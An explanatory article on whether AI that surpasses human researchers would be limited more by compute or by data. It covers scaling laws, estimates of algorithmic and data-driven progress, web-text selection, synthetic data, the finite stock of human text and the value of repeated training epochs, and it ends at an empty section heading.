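# Whether superhuman AI research needs more compute or better data, and what AI-generated training data can supply

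## What compute, data and data quality mean for an AI beyond human level

Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers have improved these systems largely by using more computing power, or compute, to set the parameters, and by training on more and better data. Until recently, people made nearly all of that data: books, web pages, computer code, and worked solutions that companies paid experts to write. Once a system does a job better than any person, people can no longer write examples better than its own work. New training data then has to come from real-world trials or from AI systems, which need compute to produce it. The question of whether compute or data runs short matters most for AI research, because a system that outdid the best human researchers could help build its own successors.

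### How a language model trains

Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, train in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly written by humans, that is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. The average penalty for poor predictions is called the loss. The model picks up whatever helps it predict, including grammar and chemistry, without anyone programming it in. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses of successive models on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and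 the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics about 0.76.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks instead of predicting what somebody else wrote. A verifier, such as a software test, a proof checker or another model, grades the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make rewarded attempts more likely. Developers call a set of tasks with a scoring rule an RL environment. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, and points out that pre-training loss does not depend on it. Models with almost the same loss can differ widely in capability. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reported Kaplan's figures for three OpenAI models with losses between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of a general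 capability index, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3.

### The scaling law

For pre-training there is a formula that relates the inputs to the result. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along smooth curves as model size, dataset size and training compute grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models and fitted the version that most later work starts from:

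L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from real training runs. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because the next word cannot always be known. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the finite amount of training text. Both terms shrink as N and D grow, with diminishing returns. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) refitted the constants on newer text and obtained α ≈ 0.28 and β ≈ 0.44. With those values, doubling the model's size cuts the first term by about 18%, and doubling the text cuts the second by about 26%.

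Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. It is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the 6 covers a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and a backward pass, in which the training program works out how to change each parameter.

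A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore faces a trade-off, because a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens. The compute-optimal choice is the model size (N) and number of training tokens (D) that give the lowest loss for that budget. On the 2020 estimates, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, keeping the ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as the earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every measure. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%.

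Extrapolating the rule gives a sense of the quantities involved. These are the estimates of Hoffmann and colleagues for compute-optimal models:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 1.3 × 10^28 |

For comparison, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家.

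The formula's constants are less certain than they appear. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) attempted to replicate the original fit from partly reconstructed data and found its confidence intervals implausibly narrow, though the corrected fit still supported equal scaling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-token rule minimises loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Many developers train smaller models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. This further increases demand for text, while the stock of human writing is finite.

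A deeper reason for caution in applying the formula beyond human level is that none of its terms represents research ability greater than that of the people who wrote the training text. D counts tokens, whatever the skill of their writers, and L measures how well a model predicts text of a given kind. Predicting an expert's next line can demand more than writing it, so a model with low loss on human text may have more than human ability, and OpenAI's mathematical results also suggest this. But the formula can neither confirm nor refute the "Abstraction Barrier" hypothesis discussed in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which holds that systems trained mainly on human work stay within existing human concepts and outdo people only in speed and memory.

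### Quantity, quality and coverage

A token count leaves out so much that we need to be more specific about what "more data" means. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three ways data can fall short.

- Quantity is how much there is of a kind of data the developer already has. More encyclopaedia articles would add quantity.
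- Quality is the level of skill the data shows. Experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems have higher quality than average students' attempts at them.
- Coverage is the range of skills and situations in the data. If a dataset holds only finished financial spreadsheets, a recording of an analyst building one adds coverage.

Plenty of compute, data or data quality does not make up for a lack of the others. For example, a trillion more web pages will not contain an analyst's keystrokes. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that for most work, the written record contains descriptions and advice but not the steps themselves, so training on it is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text is the work. AI research lies somewhere in between, since its code is abundant but, as Forethought notes, far less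 data shows good research judgement, such as which experiment to run next. Quality is a separate problem above human level, because the best that experts can demonstrate, which Forethought calls the "human-quality ceiling", is no longer good enough.

Synthetic data, meaning training data that an AI model produces, is the proposed remedy for all three shortages. Different kinds of synthetic data differ a good deal in what they can add.

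Rewritten human text is the most modest kind of AI-generated training data. Qin and colleagues, for instance, had a small model rephrase each web document up to sixteen times, as questions and answers, a table or a list of FAQs. The facts still come from the original document, and the gain comes from presenting them in several forms.

Newly written text has no single source document. An AI might write a textbook chapter, or thousands of worked examples of a technique that has no human tutorials because an AI has just invented it. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, often uses such text. New text can fill gaps in the training data, but the process does not guarantee that it is correct. Repeated training on model output can also cause model collapse, in which models lose information, starting with rare cases.

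With checked attempts, a model tries a task many times and a verifier picks out the successes. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) describes RL as using compute against a verifier to find good data, with hundreds to thousands of attempts per task. The verifier adds information the model did not have about which attempts worked. The best of a thousand attempts may well be better than what the model usually produces and than anything in the human record. This makes checked attempts the most plausible route past human quality wherever a trustworthy verifier exists.

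### Two questions inside "superhuman AI research"

People who disagree about compute and data are sometimes answering different questions. One is what a system needs in training to exceed the best human researchers, and the other is what it would then need to make discoveries.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats compute and data as separate inputs in its model of AI progress. Training compute, training data and the efficiency of the algorithms together determine what an AI system can do. The system's abilities, along with human labour, compute for experiments and compute for running the AI researchers, determine how fast the algorithms improve. Research compute, which is used for experiments and for producing data, is separate from the compute used for final training runs.

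What limits building a superhuman AI researcher can differ from what limits using one. A laboratory with ample chips might never build one if it had nothing from which to teach research judgement. If it did have one but had few chips to spare, it would pile up ideas that it could not test. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Experiments would then be in shorter supply than thinking. Forethought adds that researchers can reuse the same training data across experiments, so more experiments need more compute but not necessarily more data.

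How much this matters varies by field. An AI system can change a training method, run it and measure the result inside a data centre, but Chan and colleagues observe that feedback in biology tends to be slower, noisier and more expensive. So a system could be superhuman at AI research and still lack what it needs to become superhuman at medicine.

### Compute and data as a matter of price

Compute and data are also partly interchangeable. Better data reduces the training compute needed for a given ability (a compute efficiency gain), and compute can be used to produce data. Qin and colleagues modify the scaling law to include such data by replacing the data term with B/(D + ηD′)^β, where D is the number of fresh tokens, D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η is how useful each of those is relative to a fresh token. An η of 1 means they are as good as new human text, and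 an η of 0 means they add nothing. In their experiments η fell as D′ grew, so the total benefit levelled off. They don't count the compute used to write the paraphrases, so the total compute needed is higher than their training figures suggest.

A developer can instead save data by enlarging the model, up to a limit set by the formula. At the compute-optimal point, the size penalty is β/α times the data penalty. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so the developer could cut the text until the data penalty had risen by the same amount. This would reduce the data by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β), which is about 8.5 with the constants of Qin and colleagues and about 10 in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, which uses the 2022 constants. A factor of ten is small compared with the gap between models and people in sample efficiency, meaning how little data they need to reach a given skill.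 The essay estimates that a person takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions.

When training data comes from checked attempts, the compute needed depends on how often the model succeeds. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries, each correct solution takes about a thousand attempts, plus the checking. At one success in a billion the method is hopeless in practice, which is why human examples still matter as a starting point. The question of compute or data is therefore better put as how much compute it takes to produce data as useful as the human data that has run out, and whether that amount rises as systems improve.

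### Three positions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that if AI systems come to build their own successors, the pace of progress will depend on how much compute they have and how quickly they learn to use it more efficiently. On this view, ideas would be plentiful, and progress would be limited by how many experiments the systems could run and how fast. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed, because nobody outside the companies knows whether useful experiments must grow as the largest training runs do.

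Others think data is the limit. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay attributes most recent progress to more and better data. Reed argues that for most tasks the relevant data does not exist in any form, so even a far more efficient learner would have nothing to learn from. He thinks simulation would not help, because an AI cannot grade itself on work it does not yet understand. His essay is mostly about other fields, but some researchers also see data as a limit on AI research. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), data came up as a limiting factor five times.

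A third camp expects AI-generated data to remove the data limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) sets out the reasoning: checking an answer in mathematics or programming is easier than finding one, so AI can produce verified examples in bulk, train better successors on them, and in time devise a way of learning that needs little real-world data. Forethought defends a weaker claim, that data above human quality will cost more and slow progress, but that progress will still accelerate. Generating the data takes compute in either case, so if these views are right, compute may again be the scarce input.

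### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody has yet observed a system well beyond the best human researchers training a line of successors, so all the evidence is indirect. Records of past progress can show which inputs grew alongside ability, but they mostly cover a period when human data was still plentiful. Controlled pre-training experiments directly measure how much of one input can replace another, but only in small models; the largest that Qin and colleagues trained had 600 million parameters. Mathematical work on training with model output can establish when errors must build up and when they need not, if its assumptions hold in practice. Systems that have already surpassed people, in board games for example, prove that generated data can be enough where checking is easy and reliable, and experiments with RL on language models help to show how far that extends to tasks where checking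 is harder. Economic models of automated research estimate how fast progress would be under given assumptions about compute, data and diminishing returns, so the accuracy of their forecasts depends on those assumptions.

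## Where past progress came from: compute, methods or data

A better model can come from more training compute, better methods (network design and training procedure) or better data. Developers have usually improved all three at once, so past models do not show directly how much each contributed. Researchers therefore express improvements in terms of compute, by estimating how many more operations an old method would have needed to match a new one.

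### Measuring an efficiency gain

Suppose a training method from 2020 needs 9 × 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain score, and a method from 2021 needs 3 × 10^20. The newer method has a compute efficiency gain of 3. Multiplying this gain by the compute developers used gives "effective compute", the amount the old method would have needed to match the newer method's result. Most of the literature calls these gains "algorithmic progress", which is misleading because they include gains from better data.

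Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the estimate that much of the later debate starts from. They assembled 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They then fitted a version of the scaling law in which parameters and tokens become more useful every year:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

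D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of a model's publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 3× a year.

This rate compounds to about 22,000× between 2014 and 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so by this estimate more compute contributed more than better methods and data combined. In a separate calculation, which averaged each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added, greater scale accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement.

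But greater scale includes more data, since developers in this period spent their extra compute on both larger models and more text. Ho and colleagues attribute 49% of the improvement between a 2012 neural network and GPT-3 to larger models, 32% to more text, 17% to getting more out of each token and 2% to getting more out of each parameter. They acknowledge that they cannot separate better data from better use of data, so some of the 17% may also come from better text. About half of the improvement in that comparison therefore depended on data in some way, though much of that half would normally be credited to more compute.

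### Why the estimates range so widely

Anson Ho, the lead author, revisited the question in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. His best guess is now about 10× a year for methods and data together, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Unlike the older figure, this estimate includes improvements in post-training. The published estimates he surveys mostly lie between 3× and 20× a year, and their error ranges stretch from about 1.1× to 300×.

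Much of this spread comes from having too little data. An estimate requires the training compute, ability and release date for each model. Companies often keep the compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which leaves few models to compare over long periods. The simplest method picks a level of ability and tracks how little compute newer models need to reach it. With only a handful of models, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

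Statistical models use more of the evidence but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods and data at any given date, which is untrue. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower than estimated.

Distillation can make training look more efficient than it is, because analysts normally count the compute used to train the student model but not the compute used to train its teacher. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. Similar undercounting can happen whenever a developer trains on AI-generated text. The savings also do not necessarily carry over to the most advanced models, because a laboratory that distils its own best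 model gets a copy that takes less compute to run and has no stronger teacher to learn from.

Ho himself finds a rate of 10× a year hard to explain. It would imply a million-fold gain in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Both are Transformers, the type of network behind almost all modern language models, and their designs do not seem different enough to account for a gain that large. He considers two explanations plausible: some methods may save more compute the more of it a developer uses, and much of the gain may have come from data.

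### Gains that grow with compute

The evidence that gains depend on scale comes mainly from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained Transformers with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components mattered little. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave a gain of 1.17×. A newer way of representing word order gave 1.44×, and a better rule for adjusting the parameters gave 1.87×. The gains also overlapped. Judging by their separate effects, four of the improvements should together have given 3.43×, but reverting all four at once raised the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33.

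Replacing the LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017, with the Transformer had a different effect. In the original version of the paper, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10^16. The reason is that its loss falls faster as compute (C) increases. With the unavoidable part of the loss subtracted, the fitted curves are:

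Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

For the LSTM to keep matching the Transformer's loss, its compute has to grow as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage by about 2.4, even if nobody improves the method.

Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of enlarging the model and the training text in the same proportion also saves more compute in larger runs. The gain approaches 10× at the top of the range that Gundlach and colleagues consider. They extrapolate to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2025, and estimate a total gain over the LSTM of 21,400×. Measured in doublings, 91% of this gain comes from two changes, the Transformer and the better balance of model size and training text.

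If that is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from the growing benefit of a couple of old ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) notes that the 21,400× shrinks to 155× if training compute stays at 10^18 FLOP, which bears on how fast automated researchers could progress with a fixed stock of chips. The effect may be even larger than Gundlach and colleagues estimate, because they assume a constant 2× gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought cites other research that found gains of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20, growing with compute in both cases.

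Scale dependence also means that the measured rate of progress depends on which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains larger and larger models of the same design. These models appear to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient when compared with ordinary Transformers.

The obvious weakness is that the conclusions about 10^23 FLOP extrapolate at least five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The experiments ran from 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stopped short of 10^17. Epoch AI objects that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. The totals are also fragile. For 2012 to 2023, the original version of the paper gave a gain of 6,930×, within a factor of about three of the 22,000× in Ho's 2024 study. The revised version gives 3,360×, and changing the gap between the two slopes by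 25% in either direction moves this to anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. The Transformer's advantage grows within the measured range, so that finding is fairly secure, but its share of progress in the largest models is much less certain.

Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with datasets. They cite a comparison in which most common web datasets differed in compute efficiency by at most a factor of three, although the makers of one heavily filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, claimed a gain of 10×. The original paper left a gap of about 3× between its total and Ho's, and some readers took this as the most that better data could have contributed. Fogelson, one of the paper's authors, replied that the paper does not claim that data must fill the gap or claim to explain improvements in capability more broadly.

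The reply matters because both studies measure progress by loss on a fixed kind of text, which misses much of the benefit of good data. A model trained on carefully chosen textbooks may answer science questions far better than one trained on random web pages, yet be no better at predicting the next word of a random web page.

### The case that data did most of the work

Epoch AI credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument that most of the progress came from improvements in data. Developers used to train on raw web text. They have since put a great deal of effort and money into moving to heavily processed and often synthetic text that closely matches the tasks they want models to perform. Comparisons between models with similar designs fit this account. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs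 far better. However, Qwen3 was also trained on much more text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality.

If developers choose training data that resembles the tests, scores will rise faster than general ability, and this may account for some of the measured gain from data. Epoch AI suspects that the distortion is modest, since models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

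Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides past gains more finely. He estimates that improvements to the learning method itself have contributed probably less than 10× since 2018, not counting the Transformer and the corrected balance of model size and training text. He treats techniques for handling much longer documents as a separate category, important but hard to quantify. Tuning software for particular chips saves a good deal of money, but the savings are limited because a chip cannot run at more than 100% of its capacity. Better data is another category. The last category consists of changes such as RL and image processing, which allowed models to do new things and are hard to express as savings.

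As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small open model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, roughly a 600× reduction. Byrnes suggests that this might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning methods, 2.5× from software tuning and 8× from data, though the 8× is a guess chosen to make the factors multiply to 600×. GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat uses much more carefully selected educational text.

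One reader of the essay objected that RL makes any division between methods and data artificial. Practice problems with checkable answers were of little use to language models until developers had a way to train on them. When a system learns by playing against itself, the method produces the data, and one could also credit the compute used to play. There may therefore be no good way to divide credit among compute, methods and data when AI generates the data.

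### Old recipes on new data

Experiments can separate the effects of methods and data, at least for ordinary web text. An experiment published in September 2026 did this for 2019 to 2025. For each year, the experimenters took one openly published model recipe (the architecture, training schedule and similar choices) and one public collection of text, then trained new models using combinations of these recipes and collections.

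The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, roughly 9 billion tokens of Reddit-linked pages, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole web. UltraFineWeb's text was selected by a classifier, a small model that predicts which documents will improve a language model's performance.

The experimenters used five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and looked for the best balance of model size and training text for each combination. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice, rather than by loss, which depends on which text a model has trained on. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from 2019 to 2025 data gave a gain of 12.0×, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7×.

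The experimenters also trained all 49 pairings of recipe and collection at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. Assigning each recipe and each collection a fixed number of points explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a better recipe raised scores about as much on old data as on new. The compute savings, however, did not multiply. Efficiency rose by 1.57× a year between the 2019 pair and the 2025 pair, or about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate savings of 12.0× and 3.7× gives about 44×. For a developer who already had the new data, the new recipe was worth considerably less than 3.7×.

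The experiment's small scale is a serious limitation. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but even a tenth of that would be a million times the largest budget here. Many of the missing gains from methods could appear between those two scales. Much research on model design has aimed to make large runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Small models don't have these problems, so the experiment measures little or no benefit from those inventions. The experimenters also did only limited tuning of each recipe, which makes the 3.7× figure less certain than its error bars suggest.

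How datasets rank also depends on the test. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. This is probably because OLMES questions are in ordinary English prose, and training on code and patents does little to help a model answer them. The Pile might well have beaten OpenWebText on a programming test.

The collections were mostly different selections from the same archive of web pages. The experimenters did not study synthetic data, work commissioned from experts or anything after pre-training. The ratio of roughly three to one therefore applies to selecting web text for small models.

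### Whether selection still helps large models

There is some evidence that selecting text helps less as compute grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the tokens. For a model with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions gave a lower loss than the full sample however long training lasted. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the full sample gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions after enough training.

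Filtering leaves less text, so a long training run must repeat it more often. Large models also proved good at learning something from poor text. Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words shuffled, and the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of these mixtures than without the shuffled documents. A model can still learn from a shuffled sentence about Paris and France that the two words are related.

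Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl may become the best choice from about 10^30 FLOP, some ten thousand times 10^26. The best filter may become less strict long before that. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that small runs did best on the 3% of documents most similar to the target tasks. At 10^23 FLOP, its fitted trends put the best choice at the top 10% of one collection and the top 30% of another. If the trends continued to 10^26 FLOP, the best choice would be about the top quarter of the first collection and all of the second.

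Together with the results on Transformers, this suggests that the three-to-one ratio overstates how much selecting web text matters in the largest models. Gains from selection seem to shrink with scale, while the most important gains from methods grow. But these experiments provide no evidence against the value of data that adds skills the web hardly covers, which now accounts for much of the laboratories' spending on data.

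### What laboratories pay for

Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, and Scale AI probably had similar revenue. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including RL environments. Some of these environments are close copies of shopping or travel websites where models can practise using a browser. Byrnes reasons that companies would not pay this much unless the data improved their best models.

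Compute is still the larger expense, and laboratories appear to spend considerably more on experiments and researchers than on buying data. This does not settle which input matters more, because much of the progress in data comes from research. Researchers built the newer web collections by training small models on different selections of existing pages and keeping the selections that worked best. The cost of such work is counted as salaries and research compute, even though the result is better data.

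Paying human experts may also matter less than one would expect from the sums involved. By one rough estimate, capping each company's payments for expert-made examples and labels at about $100 million a year would slow AI progress by less than 25%. The reasoning is that AI systems increasingly build the RL environments themselves, and that skills learned in one field carry over to others. For instance, laboratories do not seem to employ many mathematicians to write examples, yet their models keep improving at mathematics. The estimate rests on judgement rather than measurement, but if it is roughly right, laboratories can already replace a good part of human data work with compute.

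### Why the record is a weak guide above human level

Nearly all measured data gains came from making better use of what people had already written. Selection can raise the average quality of a training set towards that of the best human writing, but not beyond it. A 12× gain from selecting web text is therefore weak evidence of how much compute it would take to produce data better than the best human writing.

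Like the loss in the scaling law, the scores in these studies do not measure superhuman research ability. OLMES, for example, consists of questions that people wrote and can answer.

The most relevant period has the least public evidence. Ho's 2024 study and the experiment with old and new recipes cover only pre-training, and there are too few public figures on the compute used in later training to establish a trend. Epoch AI notes that abilities improved in the year before its essay while training compute grew little, and thinks better data explains this more readily than methods whose benefits grow with scale. If that data came largely from RL environments, the improvement would be an early sign of how much generated data can improve models. It could equally reflect a large one-off gain from practising tasks that people already knew how to set and check.

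## How far compute can replace scarce human text

Pre-training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows by only about 3% a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). If this continues, developers will have more compute than they can use on new text. They could use the surplus to repeat the text they already have, train larger models on it, or adopt training methods that use more compute. Several groups have tested how much this helps by increasing compute while holding the text fixed.

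### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated for Epoch AI that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They excluded text too poor to train on, and private messages, which raise legal problems and are split between competing companies. Because developers can train on the same page several times, the estimate is two to five times the amount of distinct text, which implies roughly 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens.

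Villalobos and colleagues forecast when developers would use all the available human text by combining two projections. One extended the past growth of training sets, and the other estimated how much text compute-optimal models would need as training compute grew. Their 80% interval was 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal model trained with about 5 × 10^28 FLOP would use all the text, and they expected training runs to reach that size in 2028. Overtraining, which means using more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, would use up the text sooner, by 2027 at five times the optimal ratio and by 2025 at a hundred times. Meta trained its Llama 3 70B model at about ten times the optimal ratio.

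In 2022, the same group forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The forecast assumed that good training text was an even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later work found that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated sources, which made the estimated stock about five times larger.

The training sets whose sizes have been published are still much smaller than the whole stock of human text. DeepSeek-V3 used about 15 trillion tokens, Qwen3 used 36 trillion, and Llama 4 Scout used 40 trillion. Microsoft AI (2026) pre-trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens of human text, which is between a fifth and a half of the distinct text implied by the 2024 estimate. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. If compute grows fourfold a year from there, it would reach the milestone of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in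 about four and a half years, around 2031. The stock therefore looks more likely to be fully used near the end of the forecast range than in 2026. However, the leading laboratories do not publish the size of their training sets, and heavy overtraining could make the date earlier.

The size of a training set is also becoming a poor measure of how much human text a developer has used. Microsoft AI chose to exclude text written by language models and tried to remove it from the pages it collected. The start-up Arcee AI used such text, and The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that the training data for its Trinity model included more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens.

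Text can also be scarce in particular fields even when the total is large. Kim and colleagues used a filtered collection of mathematical web text with 73 billion tokens, about 0.25% of the size of Microsoft AI's training set. Developers may run out of such mathematical text long before they run out of web text in general.

### Training on the same text again

The simplest way to use compute in place of new text is to train on the old text again. Developers call each full pass an epoch. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four epochs were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, and that further repetition helped less and less. As Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, the 2023 work assumed that the value of repeated text decays exponentially:

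D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, r is the number of extra epochs, and D_eff is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. R* is a constant that researchers estimate from training runs. When r is small, the bracket is close to 1 + r, so each extra epoch is worth almost as much as an epoch of fresh text. As r grows, the bracket levels off at 1 + R*. If R* were 15, for example, three extra epochs would be worth 2.7 epochs of fresh text, and no number of extra epochs would be worth more than 15.

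In this formula, repeating text can stop helping but can never make the model worse. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to overfit. It learns peculiarities of the training text that don't help it predict anything else, and its loss on new text rises. Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 study excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured both the benefit and the harm. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared them with models of the same size that saw only fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. After that, the value depended on the total number of training tokens per parameter, counting repeats. At 5 tokens per parameter, the repeated tokens in an eight-epoch run were worth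 nothing on average, or did harm. At 300 tokens per parameter they were still worth about 0.65 of a fresh token. The number of epochs at which repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones was roughly

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D includes the repeated tokens. This gives between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and between ten and eleven at 300.

The extra loss from repeating text instead of using fresh text grew almost in proportion to (R − 1) × N/U, where R is the number of epochs, N is the number of model parameters and U is the number of unique tokens. With a fixed amount of text, larger models and more epochs eventually stop helping. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict that the best choice is a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. That takes only about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, and under their training method any further compute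 would raise the loss.

### Compute-bound, data-bound and model-bound training

Qin and colleagues use their modified scaling law to divide training into three regimes for a model of a given size. Training is compute-bound while more epochs, or more rewritten versions of the text, would still lower the loss. It becomes data-bound once only new text would lower the loss. It is model-bound when even unlimited new text would not, because the model is too small to learn more from it.

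Their law keeps the exponential decay of the 2023 formula but lets the ceiling R* vary:

R* = K × (D/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

Here D counts only fresh tokens, and K is a constant. Making a model ten times larger while keeping the same number of fresh tokens per parameter lowers R* for repetition by about 60%. The compute-bound regime therefore shrinks as models grow, and compute can make up for less of the missing text. By extrapolation, Qin and colleagues expect four epochs to be a good choice only for models of about 3 billion parameters with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They expect fewer epochs to be better for larger models or datasets.

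If this is right, it is bad news for large developers, but the two groups disagree about the trend. Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens become more valuable as training tokens per parameter increase, and that model size hardly matters once this ratio is fixed. They suspect that the difference comes from how Qin and colleagues inferred the value of repeated text. A fitted curve is never exact, and where the loss is nearly flat, a small error in loss causes a large error in the estimated value of a token. When Chai and Xiong applied a similar inference to their own runs, they found no consistent trend. The largest model in either study had about 2 billion parameters, so both results are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

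### Better ways to use a fixed dataset

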